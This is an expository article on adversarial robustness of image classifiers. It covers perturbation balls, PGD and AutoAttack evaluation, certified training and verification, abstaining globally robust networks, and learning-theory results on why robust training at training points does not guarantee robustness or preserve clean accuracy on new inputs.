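# Does robust training guarantee consistent classification around test samples, and what does it cost in clean accuracy?

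## What robust training does and how its results are measured

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. When the classifier is a neural network, a training algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its labels mostly match those given for the pictures in a training set. Developers then check the network on a test set of pictures not used in training.

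A network that does very well on this check can still fail on pictures that look the same as the ones it got right. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found a tiny change that caused a misclassification for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture. After Goodfellow and his co-authors moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

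The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the same kind of network's accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With thousands of inputs, shifts too small to see can therefore change the output a lot. Random shifts mostly cancel out, so testing random points near a picture is a poor way to look for errors.

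### Which changes count as small

Researchers fix in advance the set of changes that a classifier ought to withstand. The usual choice is a perturbation ball: all inputs within a distance ε, the radius, of a given input. The norm determines how to measure the distance. For a change δ with one entry per pixel value,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}.$$

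The ℓ∞ norm limits the largest change to any single value, while the ℓ2 norm limits the overall size of the change. An 8-bit image stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of ε = 8/255 therefore lets every value move by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, and all of them may move at once. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. (A colour picture has three such values per pixel, for red, green and blue.)

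A radius is hard to interpret without its norm. If each of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale digit image changes by 0.3, the change has size 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 in the ℓ2 norm.

The ball also has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same throughout it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that changing each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Black-and-white digits stay recognizable under large changes because each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and experiments on them commonly use 0.3. Even a well-chosen ball only approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no noticeable difference, yet it can move the image far outside the ball.

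### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss over the training set small. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network f_θ gives less probability to the correct label y_i of picture x_i. With n training examples, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Only the points x_i themselves enter this expression. Robust training swaps the loss at x_i for the worst loss anywhere in the ball around it:

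$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses this objective, apart from the factor 1/n, which does not affect the solution. The sum still runs over the training examples only. Each term now covers a whole ball around its example, but there is no term for a ball around any other image.

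Mądry and colleagues state the same problem with an expectation over the entire distribution of pictures and labels in place of the sum. They correctly observe that if this expectation were near zero, almost no picture from the distribution would have a damaging perturbation. But nobody can compute the expectation, so a training algorithm minimises the finite sum instead, and a small sum does not automatically provide the same guarantee.

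### Searching for the worst perturbation

The inner maximum is the difficult part. Adversarial training approximates it with an attack, an algorithm that searches the ball for an input with a high loss. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). On small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues ran it with a radius of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. It begins at a random point in the ball, so every pixel value starts with an offset between −8 and +8. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which gives, for each value, the direction that raises the loss. It keeps only the signs and moves every value 2 levels that way. A value at +3 with a positive gradient goes to +5. A value at +7 goes to +9, which is outside the ball, and the projection puts it back at +8. In symbols, with step size α,

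$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\, y\big)\Big).$$

In an ℓ2 ball, the projection shortens the whole perturbation instead. After the last step, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed picture with its original label. The next time the picture comes up, the network has changed, so the algorithm starts the search again. A single signed step of size ε was enough in the panda example, a shortcut called the fast gradient sign method.

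Gradient steps climb towards a nearby peak of the loss, and a ball can contain many peaks, so the steps can miss the highest one. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that gradient methods would not find much higher losses, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Their digit classifier's accuracy on attacked test pictures still fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when the attack increased from 40 steps with one start to 100 steps with 20 restarts.

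PGD can also fail much more badly than that. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed its fixed step size and its usual loss function, the cross-entropy. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct label, the gradient of this loss rounds to exactly zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack cannot tell which way to change the picture. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any classification, so the apparent robustness is an artefact of how large the scores are. On one published model with 81.30% accuracy on unperturbed pictures, an attack using the cross-entropy left 79.67% correctly classified, while AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein built in response, left 40.22%.

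AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The suite has since become the common test of robustness. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank more than 120 defences. AutoAttack's inventors recommended it as a minimum test. It only searches for errors,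 so the ball may still contain some even when all four attacks fail.

### Replacing the attack with a bound

Certified training replaces the attack with a provable upper bound on the loss throughout the ball, which the algorithm usually calculates by following the whole ball through the network layer by layer. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. If the bound is below log 2, then p is above one half throughout the ball, so the network must predict the correct label there. This proves that the network is robust around that training example, whereas a failed PGD attack shows only that the search found no misclassified point. An early example, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017), presented a digit classifier with a proven test error below 5.8% for every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.1. Because that figure is for test images,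 it required proofs at the test images themselves.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) report in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training, that the more effective methods minimise an approximation of the worst loss rather than a true bound on it. Because this approximation may fall below the real value, a low training loss does not by itself prove robustness, and a separate program called a verifier has to supply the proofs after training.

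### Three accuracies and the one they bracket

A certificate is a proof, for one input and one trained network, that the label stays the same throughout the perturbation ball. A region where the label stays the same is a consistency region, whether or not the label is right. Three measures are in common use:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly.
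- Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a certificate covers at radius ε.

What one would really like to know is the true worst-case accuracy, the share of inputs for which the network is correct at every point of the ball. Suppose an evaluator tests one network on ten inputs:

| Inputs | Correct when unperturbed | Correct against the attack | Correct everywhere in the ball | Correct and certified |
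|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5–6 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8–9 | yes | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |
| **Share** | **clean: 90%** | **robust: 70%** | **true worst-case: 60%** | **certified: 40%** |

If a correctly classified input has a certificate, its ball contains no errors, so it also belongs in the worst-case column. An attack succeeds only by finding an error, so an input with no errors in its ball survives every attack. Certified accuracy therefore cannot exceed the true worst-case accuracy, and robust accuracy cannot fall below it. The figures differ because the bound was too loose to give a proof for inputs 5 and 6, and the attack missed an error in the ball around input 7. The attack and the proof both failed on all three inputs, so these results cannot distinguish them. Exact verification could, but Mao and colleagues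 note that the computation required by the best verifiers grows exponentially with the size of the network. Input 10 may also have a certificate, since a network can provably give the same wrong answer throughout a ball.

The gap between certified accuracy and robust accuracy under attack is sometimes narrow. For one digit classifier that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 0.3, certified accuracy was 93.32% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. The gap can also be so wide that it is nearly useless. Mao and colleagues trained a network with PGD on small colour photographs at ε = 2/255 and measured 72.41% robust accuracy, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test pictures within 1,000 seconds each. In such a case, a certified accuracy near zero mostly reflects the verifier's limits and should not be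 read as evidence that errors exist.

Some papers call clean accuracy "natural" or "standard" accuracy, and Rice and colleagues report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

### The datasets

Nearly all the measurements in this field come from a few public collections of pictures:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, 784 pixels each, with 60,000 training examples; usual ℓ∞ radii are 0.1 and 0.3.
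- Fashion-MNIST: items of clothing in the same format as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs; usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 128/255 in ℓ2.
- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size in 100 classes, and so with far fewer examples of each.
- SVHN: digits cropped from street-level photographs of house numbers.
- ImageNet: much larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes; 4/255 is a common ℓ∞ radius.

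### Two questions

Suppose robust training works as well as possible, so the worst loss in the ball around every training example is low, even provably low. Does the network also give the same answer throughout the ball around an input that was not in the training set?

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy in some settings but not in others. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues saw the error on unperturbed digits fall slightly with adversarial training, from 0.94% to 0.84%. The other question is therefore why clean accuracy falls in some settings, and when the loss shrinks or disappears.

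## What a guarantee at training points implies for a new input

A classifier can be provably correct throughout the ball around every training example and still fail inside the ball around a new one. In a simple example where the inputs are single numbers instead of pictures, the training set has two inputs of class A, at 0 and 0.1, and two of class B, at 0.9 and 1.0. The radius ε is 0.2, and the trained classifier labels inputs below 0.35 as A and all others as B. The balls around the class A examples run from −0.2 to 0.2 and from −0.1 to 0.3, and those around the class B examples run from 0.7 to 1.1 and from 0.8 to 1.2. None contains 0.35, so the classifier makes no error in any of them.

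Then a new input of class A arrives at 0.25. The classifier labels it correctly, but the ball around the input runs from 0.05 to 0.45 and crosses the threshold. An attacker can change the label to B by moving the input 0.1, half the permitted distance.

A threshold at 0.5 would protect the new input as well, but the training examples do not identify it as the better choice. Every threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.7 classifies all four training balls correctly, and those up to 0.45 fail on the new input. The cross-entropy loss would favour a threshold near the middle, and real networks may likewise do much better than the worst rule that fits their training data. A proof at the training points does not establish this, because it depends on the training method. A neural network also has far more freedom than a single threshold. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) warns that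 if a method behaves arbitrarily outside the training balls, adversarial examples still exist there and are probably easy to find.

### How much protection carries over

A new input close to a training example does inherit something. Let x be a training example with a certificate of radius ε, and let x′ be a new input at distance r from it, where r is less than ε. For any point z within ε − r of x′, the triangle inequality gives

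$$\|z-x\| \;\le\; \|z-x'\| + \|x'-x\| \;\le\; (\varepsilon-r)+r \;=\; \varepsilon .$$

So z lies inside the certified ball and gets the same answer as x. The new input therefore has a consistency region of radius at least ε − r. The input at 0.25 is 0.15 away from the nearest training example and inherits a radius of 0.05. Its real distance to the threshold is 0.1, but the training proofs cannot show the other half. A new input farther than ε from every training example inherits nothing, and the proofs do not even determine the answer at the input itself. (Overlapping balls sometimes protect more than any one of them does. The point 0.05, between the two class A examples, is safe all the way from −0.2 to 0.3.)

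The practical value of this guarantee depends on how far test images lie from their nearest training images, and published measurements of that distance in pixel space are hard to find. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured a related distance, the ℓ∞ distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest was 0.220 on CIFAR-10, about seven times the usual radius of 8/255, and 0.812 on MNIST. These figures do not give r because they leave out neighbours of the same class, but they do imply that any training image within ε of a test image has the same label. If the classifier is robust and correct at that training image, it therefore also classifies the test image correctly. Most CIFAR-10 test images probably have no training image that close, since two photographs that aren't near-duplicates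 will rarely agree to within 8 levels in every one of their 3,072 values.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that, with realistic training sets, the ε-balls around training examples cover almost none of the volume that needs protection, which consists of all points within ε of the surface on which natural images lie. Suppose, as a simplified case, that natural images lie along a straight line in 3,072 dimensions, with a training example every ε along it. The ℓ2 balls cover the whole line, and every point on it inherits a radius of at least ε/2. The region to protect is a tube of radius ε around the line. Halfway between two examples, the balls reach only √(ε² − ε²/4) ≈ 0.87ε out from the line. They cover a share of the tube's cross-section there equal to this ratio raised to the power 3,071, or about 10⁻¹⁹². A network may well classify points in the uncovered part correctly,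 but no proof at a training point extends there.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) show protection disappearing step by step in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. They took an MNIST classifier trained at radius 0.1 with the certified method of *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, and slightly changed the contrast and background of the test digits. Each pixel value x, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, became αx + β. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, for instance, the black background rises by 0.1 and pure white ink stays the same. The second column below is calculated from this formula, and the other results are from the paper.

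| α, β | Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy without attack | Attacks that succeed within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 97.5% | 2.15% |
| 0.95, 0 | 0.025 | 97.5% | 5.55% |
| 0.95, 0.025 | 0.05 | 97.5% | 28.5% |
| 0.9, 0 | 0.05 | 97.5% | 30.1% |
| 0.9, 0.05 | 0.1 | 97.4% | 86.35% |

Even if an original test digit had a certificate of radius 0.1, the altered digit would be guaranteed only a radius of 0.1 minus the figure in the second column, which leaves no guarantee in the last row. Attacks succeeded more often as this remaining radius shrank, while accuracy without attacks hardly changed.

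Zhang and colleagues explain such failures by distance from the training data. Using a network's internal features, they measured each test image's average distance to its five nearest training images, and found that attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded more often when this distance was larger. The explanation fits their altered digits less well, because these barely differed from the originals on the same measure, yet the networks' robustness on them collapsed. Distance in feature space is therefore a poor way to check whether a particular input is safe.

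### Certificates for wrong answers

Suppose the next class A input is at 0.6. Its ball runs from 0.4 to 0.8, and the classifier answers B everywhere in it. The input has a valid certificate even though the answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues call a classifier astute at an input only if its answer is correct and constant throughout the ball.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is certified everywhere but useless. A verifier does not use the true label, so it can certify a new input whose label is unknown but cannot show that the classifier's answer is correct.

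### Four guarantees

"Certified robustness" can refer to guarantees at four places. Each guarantee holds only for the chosen norm and radius, and only for the exact network used in the proof. If a developer retrains or compresses that network, the proof no longer applies. The guarantees differ in their other requirements.

| Guarantee | What it covers | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| At a training example | The ball around that example | None, but a new input inherits at most a remainder |
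| At one new input | The ball around that input | Someone must compute a certificate for it |
| On average | An estimated share of future inputs | Future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data |
| At every input | Any two inputs within ε of each other | The classifier may decline to answer |

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) distinguish between certification during training, in an evaluation before release, and at the moment of use. They complain that the literature often doesn't make clear what a certified defence guarantees about a model's overall behaviour.

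### A certificate for the new input

A verifier can check an input whether or not it was in the training set. It would issue no certificate for the input at 0.25, because the ball around that input crosses the threshold, but it would issue one for an input at 0.12, whose ball ends at 0.32.

In use, the network may receive an input that an attacker has already changed, so any certificate covers a ball around the altered input rather than the original. Mangal and colleagues prove that this does no harm if the attacker moved the input by at most ε. The original is then within ε of the altered input, so it lies inside the certified ball and gets the same answer. Suppose an attacker moves an input from 0.25 to 0.4 and so gets the answer B. The ball around 0.4 runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and crosses the threshold, so the verifier does not certify the answer, and the system can reject the input or pass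 it to a person.

Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can still make a model less useful by causing certificates to fail. The input at 0.1 has a certificate, but if the attacker moves it to 0.2, the ball around it reaches 0.4 and the system rejects an input that it would have handled correctly. A certificate of radius 2ε at the original input would prevent this, because an input moved by up to ε would inherit a radius of at least ε and still pass.

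### An average from held-out data

Developers usually report certified accuracy on a test set. Consider a figure of 64.41% on 10,000 held-out inputs, whose source comes in the section on certificates computed on test inputs. This is an estimate p̂ of the true share p, the chance that a new input from the same distribution will be both correctly classified and certified. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two can be. For n independent inputs,

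$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is about 0.0136 for n = 10,000. With 95% confidence, the true share is within about 1.4 percentage points of 64.41%, or between roughly 63.0% and 65.8%. The calculation uses no information about the network, so it applies equally well to models of any size.

Fewer inputs make the interval much wider. According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers who certify by sampling random noise typically evaluate on only 1% of the ImageNet validation set, or 500 images, because their methods are slow. With 500 images, the margin grows to about 6.1 points.

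The inequality also requires that nobody used the held-out inputs to choose the network. If a developer compares 100 networks on the same 10,000 inputs and keeps the best, a margin of about 2.0 points holds for all 100 at once. Training images don't meet this condition because the training algorithm fitted the parameters to them. Bounds based on training data need the sample-size theorems in the next section.

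Mangal and colleagues prove that expected accuracy cannot fall below the true certified accuracy, however an attacker perturbs the inputs, as long as each change stays within ε. Their theorem assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes within a ball. It also covers only changes to inputs from the original distribution. The greyed digits of Zhang and colleagues come from a different distribution even before they are perturbed, so certified accuracy measured on the ordinary test set does not apply to them.

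About 64 of the next 100 inputs should be classified correctly and certified, but this average doesn't show whether a particular picture will be among them. To find out whether that picture has a certificate, you have to run the verifier on it.

### A classifier that may abstain

No useful classifier can keep its answer constant around every possible input. If it ever gives two different answers, then somewhere on the way from one input to the other the answer changes, and inputs next to the change have no consistency region of radius ε. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, get around this by allowing the classifier to abstain, with an extra output written ⊥. They call a classifier F globally robust at radius ε if, for every pair of inputs,

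$$\|x_1-x_2\|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1)=F(x_2)\ \text{ or }\ F(x_1)=\bot\ \text{ or }\ F(x_2)=\bot .$$

A classifier that abstains whenever it lacks a certificate of radius ε never assigns different class labels to two inputs within ε of each other. On the number line, with a radius of 0.2, it abstains between 0.15 and 0.55. It still labels all four training examples but abstains on the problematic input at 0.25.

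For a neural network, Leino and colleagues use Lipschitz constants, which limit how much an output score can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose the network gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog", the runner-up, a score of 3, and neither score can change by more than 2 per unit. Within a radius of 0.4, "cat" can lose at most 0.8 and "dog" can gain at most 0.8, so "cat" stays ahead, 4.2 to 3.8. Within 0.6 the bounds would let "dog" overtake it, and the network abstains. In general, it gives the answer j only if

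$$y_j \;>\; y_i + (K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon \quad\text{for every other class } i,$$

where y is a class's score and K an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. The bounds hold over the entire input space, so a developer computes them once after training, and checking a new input costs next to nothing.

A network that abstains whenever this test fails at radius ε/2 is globally robust at radius ε. If two inputs at most ε apart both get answers, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each. That point must therefore share both answers, so the two answers are the same.

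The same midpoint argument applies to every classifier. If a classifier gives two inputs different labels and certifies both at radius ε, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that among 10,000 MNIST digits, the closest two with different labels are 3.03 apart in the ℓ2 norm. One of the radii that Leino and colleagues used for MNIST is 1.58, which requires a distance of more than 3.16. No classifier can therefore label both digits correctly and certify both at this radius.

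Global robustness needs no assumption about where inputs come from, so it also holds for blurred photographs and random noise. A classifier can easily achieve it by always abstaining, but is then useless. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network comes close to this. Leino and colleagues computed a Lipschitz bound on the order of ten million for one such network, and its certified accuracy was 0.0%. They therefore trained networks to keep the bound small, and reduced it to 15.8. The resulting network classified 77.0% of test images correctly when it could not abstain, and 58.4% correctly with a certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. How often such a classifier gives a useful answer still depends on the input distribution, and is measured as an average over held-out data.

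### Attacks outside the assumptions

An attacker has no obligation to use the norm in which the defender computed certificates. Cullen and colleagues show that for inputs with d values, a certificate of radius r_p in the ℓp norm covers ℓq attacks only up to

$$\min\!\big(d^{\,1/q-1/p},\,1\big)\; r_p .$$

For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate at the usual radius of 128/255 protects against ℓ∞ changes of about 2.3 levels per pixel value, well short of the usual 8. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes up to 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 radius. Rotating a picture generally changes it by more than either certificate covers. Mangal and colleagues, defending this line of research two years earlier, treated robustness in these norms as a minimum requirement. They pointed out that researchers have adapted the same methods to rotations by limiting the angle instead of the pixel change.

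Attackers can also exceed the radius. An attacker who moves a class A input by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, produces an input with a valid certificate of radius 0.2 for the answer B. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot use a certificate to tell a clean input from an attacked one. This is compatible with the theorem of Mangal and colleagues, which assumes that the attacker stayed within ε. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant against such an attacker, but the two groups disagree about whether a defender may assume that the attacker stayed within ε.

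Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable information a certification method currently gives a user. Mangal and colleagues disagree, holding that a failed check guarantees nothing, and they have the better case. A check may fail only because the verifier's bounds are loose, whereas a certificate rules out every successful attack within its norm and radius.

Cullen and colleagues grant that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users careless about other precautions. This is a prediction about behavior, which a theorem about perturbation balls can neither support nor refute. They also worry that certificates help attackers, who can skip searching within a published radius. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, and presenting each one as an assurance tied to a specific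 kind of attack, perturbation size and data distribution.

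## Learning theory on robustness at unseen inputs

Certificates at training examples protect new inputs only in part, if at all. Learning theory offers a weaker guarantee about average error, which, like an average from held-out data, does not establish robustness at any single picture. The robust error of a classifier is 100% minus its true worst-case accuracy on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. The robust training error is the same quantity on the training examples. The theorems below concern when a low robust training error implies a low robust error.

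### How many examples robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analysed two overlapping clouds of points. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has d entries and equals yθ plus noise, where θ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know. The noise in each entry is normal with standard deviation σ. The length of θ is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1, while σ may be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions, the noise in any single entry can therefore be much larger than the signal, but the signal adds up across entries.

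One example is enough to learn this task in the ordinary sense. A learner with the example (x₁, y₁) can use the weights w = y₁x₁ and label new inputs by the sign of w·x. With high probability, this rule errs on at most 1% of new inputs. For robustness in the ℓ∞ norm, the learner can average yᵢxᵢ over n examples, and the robust error stays below 1% once n exceeds a constant times ε²√d. (This applies to radii between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. Below that range, one example still suffices.)

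The reason is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for linear models: an attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With one example, most of that sum is noise. Noise in the weights largely cancels out when the classifier scores an unperturbed input, but the attacker can exploit all of it. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and ε = 0.25. The model's definition then gives approximately these figures:

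| Training examples | Average score of the correct label | Spread of that score (standard deviation) | Loss of score under attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 10,170 | about half |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,840 | 7,330 | about 7% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,350 | 5,380 | below 0.1% |

The clean error is below 0.1% in every row. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the number of examples needed grows with σ², which here grows with √d.

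Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, any algorithm's expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is about the error of a classifier that always gives the same label. In the proof, θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is a vector z, and a new input is distributed around z if its label is +1 and around −z if its label is −1, with the same spread. When every entry of z is at most ε in size, the attacker can subtract z from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones. The two distributions then coincide, so no classifier can tell them apart. With few examples, the entries of z are small, with a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)). The largest of the d entries is about √(2 ln d) times as big, which accounts for the logarithm in the bound.

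The theorem is more useful for explaining a mechanism than for predicting a number. With d = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10, and ε = ¼, the expression ε²√d / log d is 0.43 before multiplication by an unspecified constant, so the lower bound rules out almost nothing.

The gap also depends on the distribution of the data. In a second model from the same paper, every entry of x is +1 or −1 and matches the corresponding entry of yθ with probability ½ + τ, where τ is on the order of d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for a clean error of 1%, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But an attacker who moves each entry by less than 1 cannot change any sign, so a classifier that first replaces every entry with its sign removes the perturbation and needs only one example for a robust error of 1% as well. Schmidt and colleagues found that a built-in thresholding layer greatly reduced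 the number of examples that robust training needed on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

The extra examples may not need labels. A classifier can fail on a ball in only two ways: its answer at the centre is wrong, or its answer changes somewhere in the ball. Hence

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \Pr(\text{wrong at the input}) \;+\; \Pr(\text{answer changes within the ball}).$$

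The last term is the share of inputs without a consistency region of radius ε, and estimating it doesn't require the correct labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) used a decomposition of this kind to argue that, with enough unlabelled data, robust generalization can be almost as easy as ordinary generalization.

### When minimising robust training error fails

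The VC dimension of a class of classification rules is the largest number of points on which the rules can produce every possible labelling. If it is finite, then with enough examples every rule in the class has nearly the same ordinary error on new data as on the training data, whatever the distribution. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee this for robust error, even when the dimension is 1.

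A small version of the construction uses 300 inputs whose balls do not overlap and whose correct label is +1. Each rule in the class labels every point +1 except for 100 isolated points, its flaws. Each of these flaws lies inside the ball of a different input, but never at the input itself. The class has one rule for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two rules share a flaw. The VC dimension is at most 1, because no pair of points can receive all four combinations of labels.

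Now suppose the data come only from the 200 inputs where one particular rule has no flaw. That rule has a robust error of zero. A learner with 100 training examples can easily find a rule without flaws in any of the training balls. The chosen rule's 100 flaws must then lie around inputs missing from the training set. At least 200 inputs are missing: the 100 that never occur and at least 100 that can. The training data contain no information about which missing inputs can occur, so on average at least 50 flaws lie around those that can. The learner therefore has perfect clean accuracy, perfect robust training accuracy and, on average, a robust error of at least 25%.

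The general theorem states that a class of this kind exists for every sample size. Given that many examples, any algorithm that must return a rule from the class has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues then combined these classes into a single class, still of VC dimension 1, for which no number of examples is enough for such an algorithm to guarantee low robust error.

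The learner can avoid this problem by returning a rule from outside the class, which is called improper learning. In the example, a majority vote among any three rules is correct everywhere, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point. More generally, Montasser and colleagues run robust training on many small subsets of the training data and combine the resulting rules by a vote that is correct throughout every training ball. The vote can be reconstructed from a short list of training examples, and a rule with such a short description is very unlikely to fit a large training set by luck. This method works for every class with a finite VC dimension, although the number of examples it needs can be exponential in that dimension.

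Nobody would use a class like this in practice, and the theorem gives no reason to expect isolated flaws in neural networks. The remedy is also an ordinary one for networks, since a vote among several networks is itself a larger network. However, the theorem does rule out a general proof that infers low robust error from only a finite VC dimension and a low robust training error. A valid proof has to use some further property of the networks, the training algorithm or the data. One sufficient property is that the class of robust losses (for each rule, the function that marks which examples have an error in their ball) has a finite VC dimension. In the construction above, that dimension can be arbitrarily large even though the rules themselves have dimension 1.

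### How large the network must be

Even with unlimited data, a network may be too small to represent a robust classifier. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the network size needed to classify training data robustly with the size needed for new data. It considers two classes of inputs at least 2s apart, and networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

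For a training set of N examples and any radius below s/2, a network with about Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can correctly classify every point in the ball of that radius around each training example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Nd is about 154 million, which is large but feasible.

Robust classification of new data can require a far larger network than robust classification of the training data. Li and colleagues constructed two classes that a linear rule separates perfectly, yet every network with fewer than roughly (2s)^(−(d−1)/6) parameters has a robust error above a fixed positive constant. Their construction places one input at each point of a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one class and slightly below ½ for the other, so a rule that uses only this coordinate classifies every unperturbed input correctly.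 But an attacker can move the last coordinate to exactly ½. The network must then infer the label from the grid position, and the labels on the grid may follow any pattern. Storing an arbitrary pattern takes about one bit per grid point, and the number of grid points is exponential in d.

The theorem assumes a balanced distribution, meaning that no part of the grid has much less probability than under a uniform distribution. It covers radii up to any fixed fraction of s. It extends beyond ReLU networks to every kind of model whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

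The expression exceeds 10³³⁶ when 2s is set to 0.220, the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. This is not an estimate for CIFAR-10, because it applies to the worst arrangement of labels, in which knowing the label at one grid point doesn't help predict the next, whereas photographs of cats have a lot in common. Well-separated classes guarantee that a robust classifier exists, but the result shows that it may not fit into a network of practical size. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, rather than poor algorithms, causes low robust accuracy on test data. Their theorems are compatible with this but do not establish it for real images.

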